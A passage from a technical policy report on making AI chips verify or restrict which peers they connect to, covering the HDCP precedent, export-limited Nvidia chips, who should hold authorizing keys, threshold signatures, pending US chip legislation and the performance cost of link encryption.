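Much of the same technology could support a weaker rule, under which chips connect freely but can prove to an inspector what they connected to. Petrie and colleagues call this configuration verification in their 2025 overview. An owner could use it to show that its chips run only in small clusters with slow outside connections, which might exempt the owner from closer scrutiny. A data-center operator could use it to show that all the chips it bought are connected in the same place, so none have gone missing.

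The inspector would send each chip a fresh random number. The chip would sign a reply containing that number, its own identity, its firmware measurements and the identities of all the peers it had authenticated since the last inspection. The inspector could use these lists to map the whole network and count the chips in each connected part. In the torus of 4,096 chips, each reply would list only six peers, but the inspector could find all 4,096 chips by following the links. If the owner withheld one chip's reply, that chip would still appear in its neighbors' replies.

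A cluster not connected to anything on the list would not appear, so the inspector would also need a record of which chips the owner had bought. O'Gara and colleagues give selective reporting as a main reason to verify cluster configurations.

Chips that only report their peers, rather than refusing unauthorized ones, need identity keys, a mutual check, session keys bound to both identities and a protected log of past peers. They do not need membership credentials, a trustworthy clock or a way to close links. The ability to turn encryption off is also less of a problem for reporting. A chip that runs without the check evades a restriction, but under reporting it would have a gap in its log that an inspector could ask about. The log would have to record when the chip used its links without protection, which Blackwell's attestation is not known to do.

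Refusing unauthorized peers prevents a violation without relying on catching and punishing someone afterwards, so it could bind an actor who did not care about punishment. It can also be more private, because a chip can enforce a limit by itself without revealing how its owner has arranged the cluster. However, Petrie and colleagues consider enforced rules somewhat harder to build than verification, and they warn that whoever sets the rules gains a great deal of power over the chips with very few resources.

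They also describe an arrangement between the two. An owner could commit its own chips to a limit for a fixed period, and not even the owner could cancel the commitment early. During that period, the chips would enforce the limit and prove to others that they were doing so. Two rival developers might each accept such a limit if the other did the same, without giving a regulator the power to impose one. This would mainly be easier to agree to than a restriction from outside. It would be no easier to build, because the chips would still need the credential check, the closed default and the clock.

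For an owner who answers to a regulator and could face a large fine, reporting probably achieves most of what a restriction would, with fewer changes to the chips. The case for refusing is strongest for exported chips that an inspector may never see again. The new owners of those chips would also have the motive and time to attack the check.

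## What happened to earlier links that refused unapproved devices?

The closest precedent is High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), the copy protection on HDMI and other video cables. When a disc player sends a film to a television, HDCP checks the television's identity, encrypts the link and counts any devices connected beyond it. The player refuses to send the film if one of those devices is on a revocation list. Intel designed HDCP, and its subsidiary Digital Content Protection LLC issues the keys and licenses. HDCP has most of the parts a restriction on AI chips would need, but its first version relied on a single secret, which leaked in 2010.

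### How version 1 recognizes a television

Every version 1 device has 40 secret keys, each 56 bits long, and a public identifier of 40 bits, exactly 20 of which are ones. Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003), the specification for version 1.1, describes how a player and a television connect:

1. The player sends its identifier and a random number, and the television replies with its own identifier.
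2. The player adds up the secret keys that match the ones in the television's identifier. If bits 1, 2 and 4 are ones, for example, it adds its keys 1, 2 and 4.
3. The television does the same with its own keys and the player's identifier. If both devices have genuine keys, the two totals are equal.
4. Each device combines its total with the random number to get an encryption key and a short check value. The player starts encrypting if the check values match.
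5. While the film plays, the two devices compare new check values, normally every two seconds. If one is wrong, the player stops treating the television as approved.

The totals match because the licensing body calculates every device's keys from one secret table of numbers, which reads the same across as it does down. Here is a small version, with three keys per device instead of 40:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\2&4&5\\3&5&6\end{pmatrix}$$

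Suppose the player's identifier is 110 and the television's is 011. The player's keys are 3, 6 and 8, the sums of the first two columns. The television's keys are 5, 9 and 11, the sums of the last two columns. The player adds its second and third keys and gets 6 + 8 = 14. The television adds its first and second keys and gets 5 + 9 = 14.

This method needs only addition, so it is cheap to build into a television. But anyone who has the table can calculate valid keys for any identifier. Because the keys are sums, someone who extracts them from about 40 devices can also calculate every other device's keys without the table.

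### Counting devices and revoking them

A repeater, such as a home-theater amplifier, receives the film and passes it on to other devices. It collects the identifiers of everything connected beyond it, including devices behind other repeaters, and sends the list to the player. The list comes with a hash that depends on a secret the repeater shares with the player, so nobody can remove an entry along the way. In version 1, the player refuses to continue if the repeater reports more than 127 devices or more than seven levels of connections.

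HDCP counts devices beyond a device's immediate neighbors, and a chip in a torus can't do that by counting its own links. Video equipment forms a tree, so all the counts add up at the one player at the top. But AI chips send data in both directions and around loops, so someone would have to decide which chip collects the list of connected devices. HDCP's limit of 127 devices also applies to each player separately, so a second player can supply another 127.

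The count is accurate only if every repeater reports its connections correctly. A device with genuine keys could identify itself as an ordinary television and secretly pass the film to any number of screens. On an AI link, a compromised switch could hide GPUs in the same way.

The player also checks each identifier against a revocation list signed by the licensing body. Viewers receive new lists automatically with new films. Version 2 players must be able to store a list of about 5 kilobytes, enough for 944 identifiers. The format allows longer lists, but older players may store only the first part. Manufacturers can buy keys for a million devices in one order, so the list is suited to occasional thefts but would be far too short for a widespread compromise.

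### What one leaked secret did to version 1

In September 2010, someone published the master key for HDCP version 1, the secret table, and Intel confirmed that it was real, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. The table is 40 by 40 numbers of 56 bits each, or only about 11 kilobytes. An Intel spokesperson said the company could use it to generate working device keys, TechSpot reported.

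Revocation could no longer stop anyone who had the table, because they could calculate keys for another of the roughly 138 billion valid identifiers whenever the licensing body revoked one. Replacing the table would not have worked either, because devices with keys from a new table could not have connected to the ones people already owned.

*Reposted* (2012), a cryptographer's blog post about version 2, describes the leak as effectively killing version 1. That seems right about version 1 as a technical barrier, but it remained a commercial product. Intel expected several hundred licensees to keep using it and pointed to US copyright law as a remedy against anyone selling devices that exploited the leak. Digital Content Protection LLC's *Licensing* page still offers version 1 licenses.

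The leak also did not immediately make copying easy for everyone. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quotes a prediction that piracy might spread more slowly than it did after DVD protection was cracked, because exploiting HDCP would take custom hardware. Needing custom hardware would be little obstacle to the owner of a large AI cluster.

### Version 2 gives each television its own key

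The licensing body had already published version 2 in October 2008, seven years after cryptographers found serious weaknesses in version 1. Version 2 replaces the secret table with ordinary public-key cryptography. Each television has its own private key and a certificate signed by the licensing body. The player checks the certificate and encrypts a secret with the television's public key, so only that television can recover it.

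The player then times the television's answer to a message, which must arrive within 7 milliseconds. This limit makes it harder to relay the exchange to a distant device over the internet. This table compares version 1.1 with version 2.2, as set out in Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2012).

| | Version 1.1 | Version 2.2 |
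|---|---|---|
| How a television proves its identity | 40 secret keys, calculated from a shared table | Its own private key and a signed certificate |
| Encryption | HDCP's own cipher, with 56-bit keys | AES, with 128-bit keys |
| Distance check | None | An answer within 7 milliseconds |
| Most devices behind a repeater | 127 | 31 |
| Most levels | Seven | Four |
| What a thief gains from one television's keys | That television's identity, and about a fortieth of what it takes to calculate everyone's keys | That television's identity |

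All version 2 devices still share one secret, a 128-bit constant used in encryption. Someone who learned it could not pose as an approved television, because that also requires a private key with a certificate. But the constant is the only permanent secret a player has, so a television cannot tell one player from another. Version 2 therefore checks identity in one direction, as PCIe normally does, whereas two GPUs would need to check each other.

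Version 2 also has to work with older equipment. A film can carry a marking called Type 1, which forbids repeaters from sending it to version 1 devices. Films without this marking can still reach those devices, where the leaked table still works. AI chips could have the same problem if new GPUs accepted older ones with a weaker check, because an owner could then connect extra chips through the older GPUs.

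### Contracts bind the manufacturers

Much of HDCP's enforcement happens outside the devices. Under Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), a manufacturer pays $15,000 a year, plus $15,000 for each order of a million sets of keys (1.5 cents per device). The manufacturer must design its products so that people cannot defeat the protection with screwdrivers, soldering irons or widely available debugging software, and can do so "only with difficulty" using professional equipment, such as tools for taking chips apart.

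A manufacturer that seriously breaks these design rules owes its profits on the products, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million. Film companies that have signed up to the scheme can also ask a court to stop the sales.

The license allows revocation in three cases: someone has copied a device's keys into another device, the keys have leaked or gone missing, or a court or government body (the license names the US National Security Agency) has ordered it. The manufacturer normally gets 15 business days' notice and can take the dispute to arbitration. If a court allows an early revocation that the arbitrator later rejects, the licensing body can reverse the revocation or pay compensation of at most $25 per device. That limit may be reasonable for a television but would be trivial next to the cost of wrongly shutting down an AI training run.

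These contracts would work well for AI chip manufacturers, which are few and have a business to lose. They would do less to restrain the chips' owners, who wouldn't normally sign them, just as people who watch HDCP-protected video never sign the HDCP license. An authority could require chip buyers to sign a contract too, but the penalties would have to be far larger. At $25,000 per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost $2.5 billion, and an $8 million penalty would add only 0.3% to that cost.

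### Switches that reject other companies' optical modules

Checking which devices connect can also keep out competitors' products. Fiber-optic cables connect to a network switch through small plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light. Industry agreements standardize the modules' shape and wiring, so one company's module can usually work in another company's switch. But each module has a memory chip that records who made it, and some switches also check for a code from the switch's manufacturer. If the code is missing, the switch may shut down the port even though the module works.

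Switch manufacturers have a reasonable argument for refusing unapproved modules, since they don't want to support parts they haven't tested. Refusing them also lets the manufacturers charge much more for their own modules. Independent suppliers responded by programming their modules with the codes the switches check for, and some Cisco switches have a command that turns the check off.

Competitors would find a cryptographic check on AI chips harder to get around, because they would need a signature rather than a code they could copy. If Nvidia decided which devices its GPUs accepted, it could exclude another company's network cards and cite security as the reason. HDCP partly avoids this problem by licensing any manufacturer that pays and follows the rules. An authority could require similar terms for AI links, although their effect would depend largely on who held the authorizing key.

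### The A800 and H800 had slower links

Nvidia has sold AI chips with a fixed limit on link speed. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with a link speed of 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. The company said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

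These chips didn't check their peers, so an owner could still connect as many as it liked. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains how the company adapted:

- It avoided tensor parallelism during training, because splitting each layer across GPUs was inefficient on the slower NVLink.
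- It divided the model by layers and by "experts", which are parts of the model that each process only some of the text. It then scheduled the work so that GPUs could compute while data was moving.
- It put eight 50 GB/s InfiniBand cards in each server to make up for some of the lost NVLink speed.

DeepSeek worked around the H800's NVLink limit, and in 2025 it still described its links as running at 400 GB/s. This suggests that a fixed hardware limit can stay in place even when the owner is very capable, yet fail to prevent the training it was meant to hinder. It doesn't show that a much tighter limit would fail. The H800 kept 44% of the H100's NVLink speed, while the 1 GB/s proposed for traffic leaving a fixed set of chips would be about 1/400 of the H800's link speed.

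The US government stopped using link speed to identify restricted chips after a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the October 2023 rules. The new rules kept the earlier threshold for computing performance and added one for performance density (performance relative to chip area) to "preempt future workarounds".

The performance score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The A800 kept the A100's computing speed, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H800's score is about 15,800. Both are above the threshold of 4,800, so the new rules covered both chips despite their slow links.

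Nvidia could not have changed the link speed of already shipped chips to fit the new rules. The Bureau revised its licensing policy again in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An adjustable cap would work better when rules change like this.

### What carries over to AI chips

HDCP's history supports giving every AI chip its own private key. A secret shared by a whole group would repeat version 1's weakness on a smaller scale.

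AI chips would be easier to keep track of than televisions. One manufacturer can order a million sets of HDCP keys per day, and hundreds of companies have held licenses. A training cluster might have 32,768 GPUs, all from a single designer. An authority could register each GPU and ask to see some of them, which would be impractical for televisions.

A few failures would also matter less for AI chips than for HDCP. A single compromised device can defeat the purpose of HDCP, because someone who gets one clean copy of a film can share it with millions of people. Getting a ninth GPU past a limit of eight adds only one GPU. But a method that worked on every chip could be worth billions of dollars to its user, so AI chips would need to withstand professional tools, for which HDCP's requirements are fairly lenient.

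Links between AI chips would be easier to update than HDCP in some ways. People keep televisions for many years, and the HDCP license forbids changes that would stop older products from working with newer ones. AI chips stop being useful for frontier training much sooner, so an authority could phase out a weak design in a few years. Revocations would be harder to deliver, because HDCP's revocation lists arrive with new films and AI chips have no equivalent. Membership credentials that expire would avoid this problem.

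HDCP differs most from AI chip links in who can insist on the check. Film companies can require HDCP because they supply the films, while a player can send home videos and other material that needs no protection to any screen. A developer that trains its own model already has the code and data, so no outside supplier can withhold them until the links are secure, and the chips themselves would have to require the check.

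## Who would issue, hold and revoke the keys?

A chip that checks membership credentials must store a public key to check them with. Whoever holds the matching private key, the authorizing key, decides which chips may connect. Nvidia's GPUs have identity keys and session keys, but no authorizing key. A national regulator could probably start issuing credentials soonest, at least for exported chips. Several states could instead share the authorizing key. Sharing would make the key harder to misuse, but the arrangement would be much harder to set up. Nvidia would keep a lot of power in either case, because it signs the firmware that would carry out the check.

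### How customers verify an Nvidia GPU today

Nvidia burns an identity key into each GPU and says that software, firmware and the host can never read it. The company publishes its attestation certificates through a public web service called NVIDIA Device Identity Services.

Customers can send a GPU's signed attestation report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, along with measurements of the CPU's protected environment. The service compares them with Nvidia's list of known good values, called a reference integrity manifest. If they match, the customer releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts its model, to the confidential virtual machine (CVM).

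Customers can also run a verifier themselves, but they still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values. Nvidia therefore decides what counts as a genuine GPU with good firmware, and the customer decides whether to proceed.

This check normally happens once, at startup. If Nvidia's service failed for an afternoon, new jobs might have to wait, but running jobs would continue. Membership credentials that expire would make a long outage much more serious, because running jobs would lose their fast links too.

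### How an owner can add its own certificate

An SPDM device can store up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots, and slot 0 normally has the manufacturer's. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, is drafting a standard way to fill the others. Engineers from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom contributed to the draft. A data-center operator would add its certificate as follows:

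1. The operator asks the GPU for one of its public keys and sends a fresh random number.
2. The GPU returns the public key and the random number in a message signed with a key that the operator can trace to the manufacturer.
3. The operator checks the message and signs a certificate for the public key.
4. The operator loads the certificate into a slot, using SPDM's SET_CERTIFICATE command.
5. Anyone who later wants an attestation names the slot whose certificate they trust.

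Step 2 includes a signature because a certificate request in SPDM 1.3 doesn't prove which device it came from. Without that signature, an owner could get around a peer restriction by generating a key pair on a laptop, having the authority sign a credential for it, and copying the private key into as many devices as they liked.

An operator that issues its own certificates can check equipment from many manufacturers against a single top-level key. It also needs to trust a manufacturer's key only when it issues the certificate. If someone stole Nvidia's top-level key a year later, the thief could make fake GPUs look genuine to most verifiers, but not to one that accepted only the operator's certificates. An authority that registered chips early would get the same protection.

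The operator can also certify a key that changes with the GPU's firmware, as an H100's report-signing key does. An authority could use this to drop a chip from its group when the owner loads different firmware. But the certificate works again if the owner restores the old firmware, so permanent revocation needs another method. The draft leaves revocation out of scope.

An authority could use one of these slots for a certificate it issues to the GPU. But the slots only store certificates that describe the GPU, which also needs the authority's public key to check other chips' certificates. The owner must not be able to replace that key with their own, because they could then approve any chip. The Open Compute Project's draft does not cover this.

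### What a thief could do with each key

| Key | Who creates it | How long it lasts | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | The chip maker | The life of the chip | The ability to pose as that chip |
| Session key | The chips, or software that manages them | One session or less | The traffic it protects, and entry to the group if members share it |
| Authorizing key | The authority | Probably years | The ability to admit any registered chip to any group |

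Nvidia's firmware-signing key is the closest existing equivalent to an authorizing key. Nvidia could use it to sign firmware that skips the membership check, without needing the authorizing key. A government could order Nvidia to sign such firmware, or a thief could steal the signing key. An authority that didn't want to depend on Nvidia could require chips to load only firmware that both it and Nvidia had signed. The code fixed in the chip would have to check both signatures, so this would probably require new chips.

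### What happens when a GPU changes hands

Suppose a German cloud company has a permit for eight GPUs, registered as group 17. It sells one of them, GPU A, to a laboratory in Brazil that has a permit for group 40. The authority confirms the sale and signs a new credential that places GPU A in group 40 and has a higher version number than the old one. Once the laboratory loads the new credential, GPU A discards the old one and accepts only peers from group 40.

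If the laboratory had no permit, the authority wouldn't sign anything. GPU A would still work alone, but all its approved peers would be in Germany. A smuggler would do better to buy all eight GPUs, because they would accept one another until their credentials expired. The German company could also keep renewing the credentials and emailing them to the smuggler. Restricting a chip's peers therefore wouldn't replace checks on where chips are.

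Longer-lasting credentials slow revocation but make outages of the authority's service less harmful. If credentials last a week and owners renew them after four days, the service can be down for three days before any chip loses its fast links. With three-month credentials renewed a month early, it can be down for a month.

A mistaken refusal would have the same effect as an outage, but only for one owner. At $3 per GPU-hour, for example, 32,768 idle GPUs would cost about $2.4 million a day. HDCP's compensation limit of $25 per device would cover about eight hours of idle time per GPU. An authority could reduce the harm by automatically extending credentials while an owner appeals, unless it had evidence of theft or smuggling.

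### What happens if the authorizing key leaks

An authority would probably keep its top-level key offline and use it only to certify working keys, which would sign the chips' credentials. Renewing credentials for 10 million chips every week would take about 17 signatures a second, so the working keys would have to be kept on networked computers, where they are easier to steal.

A stolen working key would be a manageable problem. If its certificate lasted a month, within a month chips would stop accepting both the key and any credentials the thief had forged with it.

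A stolen top-level key would be much worse. The authority could publish a replacement, but each owner decides whether to load it, and an owner with forged credentials would have a strong reason not to. Chips already sold might accept forged credentials for as long as they are in use, much as version 1 HDCP devices did after their master key leaked.

A thief could also use the key for sabotage. If a chip loaded a forged credential with the highest possible version number, it would reject every genuine credential afterwards. But the thief would first have to get the forgery onto the chip, probably by breaking into the owner's network. Limiting how far the version number can jump would also help prevent this attack.

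### Who might hold the authorizing key

Every holder in this table could revoke permission by refusing to renew a credential, but they differ in who could force them to refuse and who could overrule them.

| Holder | Who could coerce it | Who suffers from an outage or mistaken refusal | How an owner could contest a revocation | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its home government | Every owner of its chips | Under the sales contract | All its chips |
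| Owner | The owner's own government or managers | The owner | No need | The owner's chips |
| Cloud operator | Governments where it has staff or servers | The operator and its customers | Under the rental contract | The operator's chips |
| National regulator | Its country's political leaders | Everyone under its rules, including foreign buyers | In that country's courts | All chips that accept its key |
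| Industry body | The government where it is based, and its largest members | Customers of every member | Through arbitration | Several companies' chips |
| Several states | Enough governments to reach the required number | Everyone covered by the agreement | Under the agreement's own procedure | Nothing, until a thief has enough shares |

Nvidia already has most of the records and systems it would need to move GPU A to the laboratory's group. But it also sells new GPUs, which compete with used ones, so it could charge a high transfer fee or stop renewing credentials for older chips. Nvidia already has considerable power over its customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds, which are cloud companies specializing in GPU rental, must give Nvidia their customer lists before it allocates them chips. Holding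 the authorizing key would also give Nvidia power over chips it had already sold. The US government could also order Nvidia not to authorize the sale.

If the German company held the key for its own chips, it would sign GPU A over to the laboratory when payment arrived. This arrangement wouldn't restrict the company and would mainly protect against theft, because a stolen GPU couldn't join the thief's cluster.

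A cloud operator could use its key to restrict the customers who rent from it, but it can already limit their clusters by choosing which GPUs to assign them. In this example the operator is also the owner, so the key would add little. If the company went bankrupt before signing the transfer, the laboratory might be left with a GPU that worked only on its own, without links to other chips.

A national regulator could bind the owner and connect credentials to the permits and export licenses it already issues. But GPU A involves Germany, Brazil and, because Nvidia is American, the United States. If only the US regulator had a key, a German company and a Brazilian laboratory would need US permission each time they renewed a credential. If every country had its own key, GPU A would have to stop accepting Germany's key and start accepting Brazil's. Someone would have to decide which countries'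 keys a chip may accept, and any country on the list could sign as many credentials as it liked.

An industry body could handle the sale as a routine transfer under published rules, as HDCP's licensing body does for its keys. That would suit owners better than depending on one chip maker. But the body's largest members might write rules that keep out new competitors, and it would still have to obey the courts and government of the country where it is based.

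### How several states could share one key

In a threshold signature scheme, each of $n$ parties holds a share of the private key, and any $t$ of them, but no fewer, can sign together. The parties never have to assemble the whole key in one place.

Here is a small example with three states, any two of which can sign. The private key is 7, which is the value at zero of the line

$$f(x) = 7 + 4x$$

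State 1 gets $f(1) = 11$, state 2 gets $f(2) = 15$ and state 3 gets $f(3) = 19$. A state learns nothing about the key from its own share, because a line through a single point can cross $x = 0$ at any height. Any two states can recover the key together, because two points determine the line.

Suppose that signing a message means multiplying a number $h$, calculated from the message, by the private key. States 1 and 3 compute $11h$ and $19h$ separately, and anyone can combine the results:

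$$\tfrac{3}{2}(11h) - \tfrac{1}{2}(19h) = 7h$$

This is the signature that the whole key would have produced, so the chip needs only one public key and can't identify which states signed. Real schemes use very large numbers and a kind of multiplication that is impractical to reverse, because otherwise anyone could divide the signature by $h$ to get the key. The parties can also create their shares jointly, so that nobody ever has the complete key, and replace them regularly, so that an old stolen share becomes useless.

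Suppose the United States, China, Germany, Brazil and Japan each held a share of the signing key, and any three could sign. If Germany and Brazil approved GPU A's transfer, they would need one more state to sign. No state could approve or block the transfer alone, but any three could do either.

Splitting the key also protects against accidents. If each state's system were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, three or more would be down at once about 0.001% of the time. If each share had a 5% chance of leaking over a decade, the chance of at least three leaking would be about 0.12%. The real risks would be higher because failures are rarely independent. All five states might buy the same signing equipment, or three might be close allies that would act together. The US government, for example, split each Clipper Chip's escrow key between two agencies that answered to the same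 president.

Five governments couldn't discuss every renewal for millions of chips. They would have to agree on rules in advance, let machines sign credentials that met those rules, and vote only on disputes and rule changes. They would also need a way to check Nvidia's firmware, since sharing the authorizing key would achieve little if one government could order Nvidia to bypass it.

### Nvidia's and China's objections

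Nvidia has campaigned against such controls. In a 2025 post, it compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It accepts features such as remotely wiping a phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. A membership credential issued by an outside authority would be neither optional nor under the user's control.

Nvidia has since made monitoring mandatory for some customers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.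 Nothing in the announcement lets Nvidia disable a chip, so the requirement is still consistent with the company's opposition to kill switches.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* makes a similar distinction in support of location checks. It argues that timing a signal to estimate a chip's location to within about 50 miles is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, partly because the chip would keep working normally wherever it was. This seems right about location checks, but the same argument counts against a peer restriction, which would stop a chip from making connections it could otherwise make.

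China's objections may be the hardest to meet. China's Cyberspace Administration questioned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*, and Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. That dispute was over suspected features, whereas a restriction on which chips may connect would be documented and deliberate. If an American authority held the key, Chinese buyers would have a strong reason to choose Huawei's chips instead.

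The best argument for giving several states a share of control over the keys is that the international agreements Petrie, Aarne and colleagues hope for would be hard to reach if rival countries had to depend on chips that only the other side could authorize. But US export controls aim to limit China's access to computing power, so the United States would be very unlikely to give China a vote on which exported chips may connect. Joint control is better suited to a treaty that limits both countries.

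### What US law requires at the end of 2026

No US bill or rule discussed here would restrict which chips may connect to each other. The Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring security features in AI chips, but it concerns the chips' location.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the Chip Security Act on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not released the combined text, so none of the three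 bills was law.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. The final wording of the Chip Security Act may change, but *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) offered a detailed version for the House's defense bill in June. This version would have the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, a way to verify whether exported AI chips had gone to forbidden destinations. Companies could comply through on-site audits, statements from reliable US companies that all the chips are accounted for, or location signals.

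This version would be a poor basis for a peer restriction. It excludes network switch chips and doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. It also has a clause stating that nothing in the act directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", such as a kill switch. Making a chip refuse to connect to a working peer would probably count as hindering its functionality. The clause limits what the act directs the department to do but doesn't expressly ban anything, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes it as explicitly forbidding kill switches.

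The department would also have to review stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and could later require some of them. Someone might propose a peer check then, although the same clause would apply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier version that went further and had officials assess whether chips needed mechanisms to verify their workloads, reduce their performance or shut them down.

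Parts of Huizenga's version could still help an authority that issued credentials. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which is much of the information it would need to approve GPU A's resale. The department would also consider recommending looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, much as rebuilding.tech proposes for chips sold in fixed sets.

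The existing rule closest to a limit on cluster size is a US license requirement. Since 19 November, Faisal reports, overseas data centers have needed a license to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That is roughly 760 H100 GPUs, at about 15,800 points each. But the threshold applies to the computing power that a data center supplies, whether or not the chips are connected to each other, and the rule relies on the data center to comply.

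### Keys that have to last ten years

A GPU sold in 2026 might still be running in 2036 with the identity key Nvidia fused into it. A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures and Diffie-Hellman exchanges that most hardware uses today. Its operator could calculate the authority's private key from the public key and sign credentials for any chip, as if the top-level key had leaked, even if the authority had guarded it perfectly.

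AES with 256-bit keys should remain safe against quantum computers, so the link encryption would not need to change. But an eavesdropper could record the key exchange and encrypted traffic now and decrypt the traffic years later, so replacing the key exchange is urgent for customers with long-lived secrets. Attackers can't forge signatures until a powerful enough quantum computer exists, so there is more time to replace the signature scheme, although chips already sold are hard to change.

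The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. It has proposed disallowing today's elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. DMTF added all three algorithms to SPDM in version 1.4 in 2025. Manufacturers still have to build the algorithms into their devices, and the Open Compute Project's draft for adding certificates refers to version 1.3, which lacks them.

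The new signatures are also much larger. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A GPU's main memory can easily hold that, but the size could be a problem for a small security processor that stores several certificate chains.

Firmware updates could replace some of these algorithms. If a chip's fused secret is a random number from which it derives its keys, new firmware might derive a post-quantum key from the same number, which Nvidia could then certify. But the code that checks the first piece of firmware is fixed in the silicon. If that code accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, someone who could forge them could load firmware that omits the membership check. New chips should therefore require a post-quantum signature on their firmware from the start.

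An authority could also have chips require two signatures on each credential, one elliptic-curve and one post-quantum, so that a forger would have to break both. As a backup, each chip could store a second public key for SLH-DSA, which relies only on well-studied hash functions. At the highest security level, that key is only 64 bytes.

States that wanted to share a key would find ML-DSA harder to split into shares than the simple scheme above. Instead, each state could have its own ordinary key, and the chip could accept a credential signed by any three of five states. Three ML-DSA signatures would add about 14 kilobytes to each credential, which seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of being able to replace one state's key without changing the others.

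## How much speed and hardware does link encryption cost?

Encrypting NVLink reduces the link's bandwidth by roughly 5 to 18% on Blackwell GPUs, depending on the test. A well-tuned server running a finished model loses 1.5 to 3.6% of its speed, while published figures for training range from 10 to 32%. Much of the training slowdown comes from a part of confidential computing that isn't needed to restrict which chips may connect, so the restriction alone would probably slow training by a few percent.

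### Three costs that benchmarks report as one

Turning on Nvidia's confidential mode adds three kinds of delay:

- The CPU and GPUs check identities and agree on keys when a job starts.
- The GPUs encrypt the data they send one another over NVLink.
- The CPU encrypts its traffic with each GPU in software and passes it through a bounce buffer.

Restricting which chips may connect requires the identity check and the encryption between GPUs, but not the bounce buffer, which exists to hide a customer's data from the machine's operator.

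Four firms published tests in 2026 that compared the same hardware with the protection on and off. Each firm makes or sells confidential computing, so it has a reason to want low overhead figures, although some of the results are unflattering.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested eight B200s for Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They kept the disks, models and GPUs the same within each pair of runs. Verma and Drean (2026) tested eight B300s and eight H200s, which are Hopper GPUs, for Tinfoil in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* They generally did one run per setting. NVIDIA tested B300s running one large model. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 speed tests on a single GPU.

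| Source | GPUs | NVLink bandwidth lost | Speed lost running models | Speed lost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 11 to 18% | 1.5 to 3.6% when tuned, up to 48% when not | 10 to 19% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | 11% | About 1% when tuned, up to 57% when not | 21 to 30% |
| Verma and Drean | H200, with NVLink unencrypted | 6% | About 14% under heavy load | 18 to 32% |
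| NVIDIA | B300 | Not measured | 1.0 to 7.5% | Not measured |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Not measured | 1 to 59% | Not measured |

None of them timed the identity check (attestation) separately. It normally happens only at startup, so it would add very little time to a long job. Checks that took a full minute would add 0.01% to a week-long run. Large clusters often have to restart after a failure, though, and repeating those checks every three hours would add about 0.6%.

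### Most of the cost is between the CPU and the GPU

A single GPU has no NVLink traffic to encrypt, so NVLink encryption cannot explain any speed it loses in confidential mode. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, but received data from the CPU at only 11 GB/s, down from 55 GB/s.

Small transfers slowed down even more, because each one has a fixed setup time that Yin and Wang estimate at about 330 microseconds. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, they found that six small transfers at each step of generating text accounted for almost all of a 26% loss in speed. vLLM normally overlaps such transfers with other work, which confidential mode prevents. Turning off that scheduling option recovered 57% of the loss.

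Asad and Grunseid got a similar result with SGLang, another program for running models. A single B200 lost 34 to 39% of its speed with the standard version. After they moved the blocking transfers onto a separate thread and made other changes, a different model on one B200 lost less than 1% of its speed in most tests. Software changes can therefore remove most of this slowdown, at least when running models.

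Dedicated hardware could remove more of the overhead. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes how PCIe encryption engines, which IDE and TDISP use, would take encryption work off the CPU. The B200 and B300 tests ran without these engines.

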